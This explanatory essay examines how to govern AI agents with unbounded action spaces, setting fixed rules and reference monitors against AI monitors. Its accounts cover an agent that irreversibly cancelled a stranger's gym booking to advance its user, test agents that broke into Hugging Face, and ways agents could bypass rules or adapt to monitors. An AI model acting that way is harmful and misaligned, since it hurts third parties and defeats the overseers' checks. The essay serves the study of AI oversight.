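# Governing AI agents with open-ended actions, and whether AI can adequately control AI

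## What AI agents can do, and what it would take to control them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model decides, step by step, which actions to take with tools to complete a task. The model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of writing to continue whatever text it receives, and on its own it only produces text. With access to a web browser, an email account or a database, it can book flights, correct customer records, and write and run other software. People have mostly controlled ordinary software by deciding in advance what it may do. That is harder with an agent, which chooses its actions during the task, and some developers now have a second AI system check what the agent does. Whether such checking can be adequate is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on what "adequate" means.

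### How an agent works

An AI agent's model is run in a loop by ordinary software, often called a harness. The harness sends the model the user's task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text that can include a tool request, which names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as a search query or a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which replies again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request or when someone interrupts it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. It notes that this fits the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition of an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

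*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to prepare a quarterly report. The agent might read the customer database, query the accounts, fetch competitors' figures from the web, draw charts and email the result. The paper calls this ordered sequence of steps an execution path. Nobody writes the path beforehand, and the same agent may take a different one the next time it does the same task. Paths range from a handful of steps to thousands. Earlier steps can affect later ones because every result goes back into the text that the model reads. For example, a figure from an early database query can turn up in an email much later.

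Older autonomous systems were easier to predict. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, say this is because a known set of rules guided them, whereas an agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same input. Better engineering will not remove this unpredictability, since an agent saves its user work by choosing steps the user has not spelled out. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that a driverless taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every action on the way. The person supplies the goal and some constraints, and the system finds the means.

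### Bounded and unbounded action spaces

An agent's action space is the set of all actions open to it. A simple thermostat has two, heating on and heating off. A form-filling bot might contain a language model but have only five buttons to press: next page, previous page, copy the customer's name, copy the address, and submit. Ten presses allow 5<sup>10</sup> paths, nearly ten million, so nobody will inspect them all. But the action space is bounded, so a person can decide when the bot may press each button.

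A shell, a program that carries out typed commands, adds only one entry to the bot's list of tools, but that entry accepts any text, including a program the model has just written. Nobody can then list in advance everything the bot might do, which makes its action space unbounded. A browser has much the same effect because every website has its own buttons. Kaptein and colleagues call the behaviour of agents that can run code "potentially unbounded", and observe that such an agent can add to its own tools during a task by writing new functions.

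Permissions can be broader than they look. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written rules that let certain shell commands run without asking for approval. Many of those rules approve every program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action.

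*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that a company selling control software cannot list every action its customers' agents might take, because each customer defines its own tools. That is true, but the customer can still list them. Someone at a shop, for example, can define refunding an order as one action. If an agent has a shell, however, not even the customer can list every action it might take.

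Kaptein and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that most agents companies then used could not run code without constraints. But software engineering, where running code is most of the job, accounted for nearly half of the tool requests that Anthropic sampled from its business customers and other developers. Agents without such constraints may therefore be a minority of products but still do a large part of the work.

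### How much agents do unattended

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of the decisions on how to do it. Decisions on how to do it determine which files to change and which commands to run, so they create most of the opportunities for damage.

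In Anthropic's earlier study, the median run, from a user's instruction to the agent's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. New users let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. That seems plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks would also produce more interruptions.

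Across nearly a million tool requests from Anthropic's wider customer base, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Both figures are uncertain because a Claude model classified the requests without seeing the customers' full systems. Manual checks showed that it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67% of requests) than on the simplest (87%).

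These measurements predate 14 August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing user approval with an AI classifier as the default check for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission prompts turned off. Anthropic presents the new default as a way to leave agents running for hours on large tasks, so the 45-minute figure probably understates the length of long runs in late 2026.

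The only data on companies in general come from surveys, and the results depend heavily on the question asked. NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain* reports an August 2026 McKinsey finding that at least 40% of firms with a billion dollars or more in revenue were using agents at scale, up from 27% a year before, compared with 22% of smaller firms. Deloitte used a stricter standard in its survey of 501 American business leaders. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 15% had many agents working together at scale, 43% were expanding their use, and 42% were still testing a few.

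Organisations may even be growing less willing to do without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of organisations with autonomous agents. In August, 56% allowed some changes to live systems with only automated checks, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered the survey.

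### What would count as adequate control

An AI agent needs a safeguard between its request and the effect of that request. The safeguard can be a fixed rule, a person who approves or stops actions, or an AI monitor. A fixed rule is a condition written in advance that a program checks the same way every time, such as "no email to outside addresses". Such rules are not enough where nobody can list all the possible actions. An AI monitor is an AI model that reads the agent's actions, before or after they take effect, and judges whether they are acceptable. According to *Tether* (2026), many harnesses already in commercial use have such a model review commands before they run. Instructions to the agent are not a safeguard of this kind because, as Kaptein and colleagues put it, they make a bad path less likely, but nothing stops the action if the model requests it anyway.

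Computer security has had a standard for such checks since the 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report, addressed how to stop a malicious user with legitimate access. The panel thought existing machines could serve users who only sent queries to a database. Those machines could not protect anything once users could write and run their own programs. This distinction is very nearly the one between bounded and unbounded action spaces.

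Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a table of permissions. The table has a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson set three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a check that its subjects can alter protects nothing.
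- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus, and they too must then be tamper-proof and open to complete testing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody knows that it works in every case.

GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, met none of these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but switched this check off whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times. Anderson also rejected testing as a substitute for verification, because a system's security remains unknown even when a team of hired attackers finds no way in. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026),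 which applies the same requirements to AI agents, cites seL4, the core of an operating system, as proof that a real system can meet the requirement for verification.

These requirements are necessary for controlling an agent, but not sufficient. A reference monitor only has to look things up, because an outside authority has already filled in the table. *Tether* notes that existing reference monitors for agents assume structured requests with a known meaning, which an agent typing shell commands does not supply. Without a complete table, the controller has to use judgement, which can be wrong, late or mistaken in the same way as the agent's. Anderson's three tests therefore need four more: accuracy, timeliness, independence from the agent, and a person who answers for the result. The combined list is this reference's own, and no standard sets it out. A controller is adequate if it sees every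 action, judges well, acts in time, does not fail together with the agent, and answers to a person. Not failing together includes being tamper-proof, and verification is how anyone would know that the other conditions hold.

A monitor's accuracy depends on its miss rate, the share of bad actions it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate, the share of acceptable actions it flags. The practical effect of these rates depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are bad. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 actions, of which 100 are bad, a monitor with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 90 bad actions and misses 10. It also raises 999 false alarms, about eleven for every bad action caught, which a person or another system has to deal with.

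Timeliness means stopping an action before its effect becomes permanent. *Kairos* (2026) explains why this is hard for a monitor that can only allow or refuse actions. The monitor must decide as soon as the agent proposes an action, often without knowing where the agent's data came from or what the user intended, so it will either block legitimate work or let attacks through. It gains time if the system can delay the effect, for instance by having the agent change a copy of a file first. Companies that rely on people to step in are a long way from stopping actions in time. In a survey of 685 chief information officers, reported in The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026), only 10% said that they could reliably find and contain a problem agent within one to two hours. Dataiku, which commissioned the survey, sells AI software, so it has an interest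 in showing such a gap. Still, two hours is a long time when an agent takes ten actions per instruction. Speed can be dangerous even when a system can take only a few kinds of action. Automated trading programs contributed to the American stock market crash of 2010, which SIPRI's essay describes and which took about fifteen minutes.

A check's independence depends partly on where it runs. Kaptein and colleagues argue that checks inside the agent's own program amount to self-regulation. *Ring-0 by Default* likewise holds that only defences outside the model can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. It adds that a monitor which is itself a model still reads the text of the action it judges, so it runs outside the agent but is still exposed to the agent's data. Independence also depends on whether the monitor and the agent have correlated errors, meaning that they make mistakes on the same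 cases more often than chance would produce. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of the bad actions in a test that people wrote. If it shares the agent's blind spots, it may miss far more of the bad actions that the agent actually takes, and the test result would not reveal this.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, illustrates why a person needs to answer for what an agent does. In its hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and finds too late that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer, the company running the assistant, the user and the airline could each have prevented this, and each can blame the others. The paper therefore calls for at least one human entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and allows that entity to be a corporation.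 The test used here is stricter because it requires a named person with human oversight, meaning the practical ability to understand, check, stop or overrule the system. Kurt Muehmel, Dataiku's head of AI strategy, similarly advises companies in The National to designate an owner for every agent and decide in advance who has the authority to stop it.

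## Why fixed rules alone cannot govern an open-ended agent

Fixed rules are useful for controlling software because they take little effort to check, give the same answer every time, and let anyone who doubts a decision run the check again. There are three arguments against relying on them alone for AI agents: an agent can do too many things to list, harm often comes from a combination of steps that are harmless separately, and people hold agents to standards such as "reasonable" that nobody can fully spell out. The first argument is the weakest on its own, though it is the most striking.

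### Too many sequences to list

An agent that has 20 tools and takes 10 steps can use them in 20<sup>10</sup> possible sequences, or about 10<sup>13</sup>. A program that checked a million sequences a second would need about four months to check them all. This count ignores the different inputs a tool can take. If every tool accepted just 100 different inputs, the agent would have 2,000 choices at each step and about 10<sup>33</sup> possible sequences. The number has no upper limit for an agent that can write and run code.

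An agent has too many possible execution paths for anyone to approve each one in advance, but a rule can cover paths without listing them. "No email to outside addresses" excludes every path that contains such an email, and a program can enforce it by checking each email individually. The number of paths therefore does not by itself show that fixed rules are inadequate.

A rule can fail when the agent can reach the same result in a way the rule's author did not name. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to write code could write its own function for sending email, and a rule attached to the company's official email tool would not apply to that function. The company could make the rule harder to get around by applying it at the network connection, which every message has to use. But at that level the program enforcing the rule handles only data going to an address, so it is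 harder to tell a client report from a routine software update, and the rule is less closely tied to what the company cares about.

Checking the agent's code before it runs does not solve the problem either. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies this theorem to agents. Complying with a company's policy is such a property, so no checker can correctly classify every program an agent might write as compliant or non-compliant. A checker can still classify many programs correctly and reject those it cannot decide. The theorem covers all algorithms, including an AI model that reads the code, so it gives no reason to prefer a model to a rule.

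### Violations that no single step contains

The agent that prepares the quarterly report might email it to someone outside the company. The company permits every step the agent takes, but as Kaptein and colleagues observe, the email may still violate policy solely because of what the agent read before writing it.

An access list, which records the types of action each agent may take, cannot distinguish a permitted email from a prohibited one, because it checks only whether the type of action is on the list. If the company takes email off the list, the agent cannot deliver its report, but if email stays on, the agent can send anything it has read to anyone. A prompt that forbids the agent to email restricted data is even less of a solution, because it does not evaluate the email at all.

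Kaptein and colleagues replace the access list with a policy function that has four inputs:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

*A* is the agent, including its registered purpose, its owner and its risk class. *P* is the path so far. *s* is the agent's proposed next action, including its input but not its result, since the action has not happened yet. Σ is the state of the organisation, a record, shared across all its agents, of facts such as which agents have opened which kinds of data. The output is the probability that *s* would violate the policy. An access list is the special case that uses only the agent and the type of action.

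One of their example policies fits the report. Every data source has a sensitivity label. When the agent proposes to send data outside, the function returns the highest sensitivity it has touched so far, divided by the maximum on the scale. For any other action it returns 0. With invented labels on a scale from 0 to 10, the report would go like this:

| Step just completed | Sensitivity of the data | Highest so far | Score if an outside email comes next |
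|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch competitors' prices | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the customer database | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Query the accounts | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Draw the charts | 0 | 8 | 0.8 |

The company then sets two thresholds. The control system allows actions below the lower threshold, and it blocks actions above the upper one and ends the task. It pauses the agent for actions in between and can ask a person. A second policy returns 1 for any outside action by a high-risk agent unless the path already contains a human approval.

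Some violations do not appear even in the full path of one agent. Suppose a bank keeps its advisory and trading businesses apart, with an agent on each side. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks the trading agent for help. Both agents stay within their permissions, yet together they may carry information across the barrier. A policy can catch this only by using the shared record Σ.

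When several policies apply to the same action, Kaptein and colleagues combine their outputs into one score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π<sub>1</sub>)(1 − π<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − π<sub>n</sub>)

Kaptein and Khan describe the combined score as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. That is correct if the violations are independent, which they often won't be, since several policies may depend on the same fact. The score also rises quickly as policies are added. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, and Kaptein and Khan acknowledge that a large set of policies could block actions that no single policy would. In the version under development at Kyvvu, where they work, the policies' outputs are ratings of how serious a concern is, not yet probabilities, and nobody has compared them with actual violations. The paper reports no experiments.

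The access list fails in the report example, but this doesn't show that all fixed rules fail. Every policy just described is also a fixed rule, with a memory added. The memory can be very small, holding the highest sensitivity so far, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps. Kaptein and colleagues think most of the policies that organisations need are simple thresholds on a memory like this.

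The remaining difficulty is that the score is based on what the agent has read, not on what the email contains. If the agent opened the accounts first, a report that quotes only public prices scores 0.8, the same as a report full of account balances. To treat them differently, someone or something has to judge whether the email gives away restricted information.

### Two formal limits

Computer scientists worked out much of this problem long before language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms that watch a program run and halt it when it is about to break a policy. He proved that they can only enforce policies whose violations happen at a definite point and cannot be fixed by anything the program does later. One enforceable policy he describes is very close to the report rule: a program may not send anything after it has read a file. The mechanism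 needs only two states to enforce this, one for before the first read and one for after it.

A mechanism that only watches a run and halts it cannot enforce "The client must eventually receive the report", because it is never definitely too late to send it. Nor can it enforce "The email must reveal nothing about the accounts", which matters more here. The email reveals something if it would have been different had the accounts been different. Checking this requires comparing several possible runs, and the mechanism has only the actual one. A stricter rule, such as a ban on all outside email after a restricted read, gets around this but also blocks harmless reports. An AI monitor that only watches and halts has the same limit, although it may be able to guess well.

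The other limit arises when agents can change access lists. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled a computer's permissions as a table, much like Anderson's, with a fixed set of commands that alter it. In their example, Sam creates two files and, as their owner, gives Joe the right to run one and read the other. Each command only tests whether certain rights are in the table and, if they are, makes a short series of changes, with no loops or branches. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether some sequence of commands could pass a particular right to someone who should not have it.

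A company may know exactly what each of its agents can access today. But if those agents can start other agents, create tools and hand over permissions, the company may have no general method for working out which agents could gain access later.

The result applies to permission systems in general, and Harrison and colleagues stress that it does not rule out answering the question for a particular system. They gave a method for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they admitted that these were "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the paper, one of them in a proof about this simple case. They corrected the proof, and the general result stands. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, a textbook account, notes that in the same year as Harrison and colleagues' paper, Jones, Lipton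 and Snyder described a specific system for which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size.

In practice, this means picking permissions simple enough to analyse. For instance, if agents cannot create new agents, tools or files with permissions of their own, the table has only finitely many possible states, and a program can in principle check them all. But this restriction also makes the agents less flexible.

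### Standards that nobody can write out in full

People also want agents to spend a reasonable amount, send a client only what is relevant and do what the user meant. These are standards, and legal scholars have long discussed how hard it is to turn standards into fixed conditions.

Hart (1961), in *The Concept of Law*, discusses a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and a dictionary will not settle that. The people who made the rule had not thought about toy cars, so they had never decided how much peace and quiet to give up for the children's sake. Hart called this feature of rules open texture. The rule "No customer data in outside emails" also has open texture. An average over ten thousand customers is presumably fine, but an average over three might not be, and the answer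 depends on what the rule is for. The company can add a clause about averages once somebody raises the question, but it cannot add clauses for questions that nobody has raised.

In *Rules versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between the two as a matter of cost. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers settle its content before anyone drives, whereas a ban on driving too fast is a standard because a court decides afterwards what counts as too fast. Rules cost more to write but less to apply to each case, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often. A company whose agents handle thousands of refunds will see the same few situations repeatedly, which makes a careful rule for each worth writing. Standards matter most in rare situations, but people use open-ended agents largely because they can handle such situations.

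An instruction to an agent also resembles what economists call an incomplete contract, which does not specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, but people manage because law and custom supply the missing terms. For example, a builder who agrees to replace a kitchen knows not to leave the old one on the lawn, even if the contract doesn't mention it. A program that checks fixed rules can use only the background knowledge that someone has put into those rules.

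Shavit and colleagues suggest giving agents common-sense defaults to fill such gaps, such as assuming that users would prefer the agent not to spend their money. This is sensible guidance for a model, but as a fixed rule it would have stopped the assistant in their cheesecake example from buying the cream cheese as well as the plane ticket to Japan. A spending limit would work better there, but someone would have to choose it, and a limit that suits groceries will not suit an agent booking a holiday. Recognizing that the cream cheese is a reasonable purchase and the plane ticket is not requires some understanding of what baking a cheesecake involves.

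This third ground counts only against fixed rules. It does not show that an AI model can apply a standard well.

### Sending every effect through one gate

Several authors think better design could make fixed rules work, though the agent would be able to do less. That loss matters because, as Kaptein and colleagues note, a control system that blocks every task has no violations but also no value. They therefore have the organisation set a budget for expected violations and get as much useful work as it can within that budget.

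McCann controls how an agent's code can affect the outside world instead of trying to predict what the code will do. The code can calculate but cannot act directly on anything outside it. To send an email, it produces a structured description of the email, and a single gate checks the description and then sends the email or blocks it. Databases already work similarly. A program describes the records it needs, and the database software fetches them. A program can always determine whether a description carries the required permission, so Rice's theorem is no longer an obstacle.

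The gate is attractive because it covers every action. McCann calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 actions goes unmonitored. This assumes that each action has an independent 1% chance of being missed, which is doubtful for an agent that uses the same few tools repeatedly. Most of the missed actions would also be harmless. Even so, complete coverage fully meets one of Anderson's requirements, and the gate need not be slow. On McCann's demonstration system, an operation took a median of 0.23 milliseconds with the gate and 0.24 without it, over 50 runs.

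Developers bear most of the burden. Most existing agent frameworks let code calculate and act in the same place, so their developers would have to rebuild them, and McCann accepts that nobody can add the gate afterwards as an extra layer. The design may also slow early development, and the paper leaves open whether the guarantees are worth it. Coding agents would probably be affected most, because they constantly run other people's software, much of which writes to files and networks directly.

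The gate also doesn't improve the rules it enforces. McCann says explicitly that a system with a bad policy will carry it out. In the report example, a gate that checks only permissions would allow both the account query and the email, because the agent is permitted to do each. Adding a memory of the path would connect the two steps, but the gate still wouldn't determine what the email reveals.

### Limiting the agent to known actions

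Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, starts from the opposite premise to the argument from numbers. Osogami argues that an agent's action space is "well-defined at development" because people design it and can leave out anything inherently dangerous, such as launching a nuclear weapon. On this view, each remaining action is acceptable by itself, and the danger comes from long sequences of them. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes, but the proposal would apply to agents generally.

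One proposal would limit how many actions an agent may take before a person steps in. Agents could take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would send a regulator the list of permitted actions, the limit and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

The number of possible action sequences is a serious problem for this evidence. An agent with 20 tools has about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> possible sequences of nine steps, so a test meant to cover them all can cover only a tiny sample, and a tenth step multiplies the number by 20. It is also unclear what counts as one action, since a single script can change a thousand files. Osogami leaves the definition to developers, who would have an incentive to define actions broadly to stay under the limit. The paper suggests that the agent could count its own actions and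 shut itself down, but then the check would not be independent of the agent.

Osogami does not claim that anyone can list the actions of an agent that can run any code. If an agent's action space is so open-ended that nobody can ensure the individual actions are safe, Osogami considers the agent "not yet fit for deployment". This position is consistent, but it would rule out coding agents with an unrestricted shell, which many people already use. The limit on length would also interrupt a lot of ordinary work if it were set at ten actions, because Anthropic found that a single instruction to its coding agent set off around ten on average. Osogami intends the approach to slow the growth of autonomy.

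For agents that do not need open-ended tools, limiting the action space probably gives the most benefit for the effort of any measure here. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that high-risk deployments restrict code execution or confine it to a controlled environment. Shavit and colleagues propose a milder version of the limit on length, in which an agent periodically times out until a person reauthorises it. They also warn that hard-coded restrictions may become less effective as agents become more capable, because an agent could get someone else to take the forbidden action.

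### Refusing unknown actions by default

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes a system that can start with an incomplete list of actions, which the company using it extends as its agents attempt new ones. The system refuses any action that isn't on the list and records the attempt. If someone at the company sees that agents keep trying to refund orders, for example, they can define a refund as an action and write a policy that lets the system permit some refunds and refuse others.

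The record has one row for each type of action, however many times the agent tries it. Agents often try again after a refusal, so a row for every attempt could fill the table. The record includes the names of an action's inputs but never their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to store.

Until someone defines the action, the task fails or waits. This is a bigger nuisance when an agent is supposed to work overnight than when a person is at the keyboard. *Five Primitives* lists other drawbacks. Every action waits for a network round trip, a policy check and a write to a permanent record. If the control system goes down, all the agents under it stop. A governed agent also took several times as much code as an equivalent ungoverned one, although most of that code is reusable. Employees of Aurite AI, which sells the system, wrote the paper. It reports no measured results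 from customers, so nobody outside the pilots can tell how quickly refusals become less frequent.

They should tail off quickly if the agents' work is repetitive, for the reason Kaplow gives. A few dozen definitions might cover nearly everything that a customer service agent does. The method fails for a coding agent with a shell, because defining "run a command" allows every command and leaving it undefined makes the agent useless. Separating acceptable commands from unacceptable ones would require the judgement that fixed rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

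Fixed checks can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Five Primitives*, a component for verifying records was found during the system's development to have verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The paper also says that much simpler checks, inside the agent's own program, are enough if an agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works entirely within one organisation and never has to prove to outsiders what it did.

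### Whether AI has to fill the gap

Fixed rules alone are not enough to govern an agent with an unbounded action space. For a standard such as "what the user wanted", nobody has found a wording strict enough to block harmful work but loose enough to allow useful work.

A company can deal with the limits of fixed rules without using another AI system. It could ask a person to decide the doubtful cases, give the agent fewer tools, or accept a crude rule that blocks some useful work. Kaptein and colleagues, whose example shows the limits of access lists, still want policies to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same output. Otherwise the same path might pass one day and fail the next, and an auditor could not reproduce either decision. They remark in a footnote that using one agent to evaluate another seems to be "all the rage". Their framework can include such an evaluation,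 but only as one more step in the path, which a fixed rule can require before the agent continues.

This keeps the rule deterministic, but someone still has to exercise judgement. The report policy needs a sensitivity label for everything the agent reads, and another of the paper's policies requires a check for personal data before the agent touches any. Staff can label a company database once, but web pages, incoming emails and files the agent has just written have to be labelled during the task, perhaps hundreds of times a day. The argument for giving that work to an AI monitor holds only if people cannot keep up with it and a model can do it well enough.

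## The case for using AI to monitor AI

Most AI monitors are ordinary language models. They receive a proposed action, some of the steps that led to it, and a written policy for judging the action.

### How an AI monitor works

The agent's harness determines how much the monitor can read. The proposed action alone is often not enough. To catch a quarterly report that reveals account balances, for example, the monitor needs the email's text and the results of the earlier queries. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, would also give it network activity, the state of the surrounding systems and, where available, the agent's written reasoning, the text a model produces while working toward an answer. Zack Korman, whose company Embroidery sells AI monitoring, says in Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* that this reasoning is usually the clearest sign that something has gone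 wrong. But it can be hard for customers to get, because AI companies try to stop rivals from training models on it.

A monitor can return "allow" or "block", or a score that the harness compares with a threshold. In Lu and Bengio's design, the harness has more options. It can permit the action, add restrictions, request a new plan, send the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback.

A monitor that acts before an action takes effect can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for it. A monitor that reads the record afterwards doesn't delay the agent and has access to the whole execution path, but it can only limit or repair the damage. Lu and Bengio also describe a silent monitor, which receives a copy of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and reports to a person or a separate control system. It never writes anything the agent can read, which makes it harder for the agent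 to adjust its behavior to the monitor.

Running a strong model on every action is slow and expensive, so some products monitor in tiers. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, released one such product, Watcher, in February 2026. It checks a coding agent's actions before the agent takes them, looking for problems such as leaks of private data or unauthorised deletions. According to Cadena 3, a quick general check comes first and passes anything suspicious to a stronger or more specialised monitor. That monitor can ask a person for approval, or refuse the action and explain why.

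Checking actions in two tiers reduces false alarms but adds misses, because an action cleared by the first check never reaches the second. Suppose the first check misses 2% of bad actions and flags 10% of acceptable ones, while the second misses 10% and flags 5%. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 11.8% of bad actions (1 − 0.98 × 0.90) and flags 0.5% of acceptable ones (0.10 × 0.05). The strong model, which runs the second check, reviews about a tenth of the actions. It makes sense to set the first check to flag generously, because the second can correct its false alarms but not its misses.

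### More actions than people can read

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which takes 60 actions an hour, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds per action. The agents take 60,000 actions an hour, which would take 500 hours to review, so the company needs 500 people reviewing at any moment, or one for every two agents. If the agents run day and night and each reviewer works 40 hours a week, the company has to employ 2,100 reviewers. Thirty seconds is also very little time to judge an action that depends on forty earlier steps.

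Review on this scale would also make the agents much slower. An agent that took ten actions to carry out an instruction would wait five minutes for approval, whereas Anthropic found that the median run of its coding agent took about 45 seconds.

However, the company doesn't have to review every action. Anthropic's classifier judged only 0.8% of tool requests irreversible. At that rate, people would need to review 480 of the 60,000 actions an hour, which four reviewers could do. Finding those 480 is hard, because a fixed rule can pick out every refund but not every destructive shell command. The two-tier monitor described above would send people about 300 false alarms an hour along with the bad actions it caught, which is work for about three reviewers. The volume of actions is therefore a good argument for using AI to sort them, but a weaker one for letting AI make the final decision.

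Emre Kazim goes further in *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He calls the idea that people can supervise AI one decision at a time "a comforting fiction". He proposes that people write the rules, set the thresholds and take responsibility for the consequences, while a separate AI system monitors the AI and keeps records that people can inspect. Kazim is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, and he advises companies to invest in tools of this kind. His examples of human oversight failing include stock market flash crashes and runaway advertising spending. These show that people can be too slow, but the remedy need not be AI, since stock exchanges already pause trading automatically when prices move past fixed limits.

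Rahul Chandel, an engineer who has worked at Coinbase and Twilio, has a similar complaint about speed. In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, he describes how his team's platform sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, but the team had to wait weeks for legal and compliance reviews whenever it deployed a new algorithm. He proposes "autonomic governance", in which a system enforces policies on itself and corrects its own violations.

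A reader objected that governance requires a separation of powers, that law and ethics depend on context, and that a log does not make a decision accountable if nobody can follow it in real time. The reader also thought the proposal was deregulation presented as engineering. Chandel replied that people would write the rules, that he had routine compliance decisions in mind, and that anything high-stakes should go to a person. This answers much of the criticism but leaves little of the case for AI judgement. Much of what remains is software that enforces rules people have written, which fixed rules already do. The weeks of delay came from pre-deployment reviews of new algorithms, which a monitor that checks individual actions would not shorten.

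The best evidence on how many records AI agents can produce comes from the investigation of a July 2026 incident, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the three outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and about 1.2 million file fragments. They spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. At just one million tokens per transcript, one person would need over 30 years of full-time reading to get through the transcripts alone.

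Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, did most of the transcript analysis. He wrote that heavy use of AI was the only way to understand what had happened, but he half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" and was not recommending the method. His main conclusion was that nobody has good ways to oversee large groups of agents. The AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they studied, and MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that they repeatedly left out evidence and were overconfident.

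In Cadena 3, the programmer Simon Willison instead favors detailed logs of what agents do, which people can search with ordinary software. He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic should have watched their agents' network traffic more closely. Ordinary software is fast enough, and it works well when someone knows what to search for, such as connections to an unapproved address, but it can't determine what an agent was trying to achieve.

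### Cases nobody foresaw

Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the first person on the list, which moved its user up to third. He asked the agent to undo this at once, but it could not restore the booking.

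A fixed rule in the booking system could have prevented this by letting customers cancel only their own reservations. But the user did not run the booking system, and he could hardly have written a rule against a flaw he didn't know about. An AI monitor given an instruction such as "do not harm other people to help the user" could apply it to a gym queue, even if whoever wrote it had never thought about gyms. The model supplies the background knowledge needed to apply such an open-textured standard, which is its most important advantage over a fixed rule.

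But the agent that removed the booking was also built on a language model. A model that can apply a standard may still fail to apply it when it should. A separate monitor may do better because its only task is to judge the action, and it gets no credit for moving the user up the list. Experiments are needed to test whether it does.

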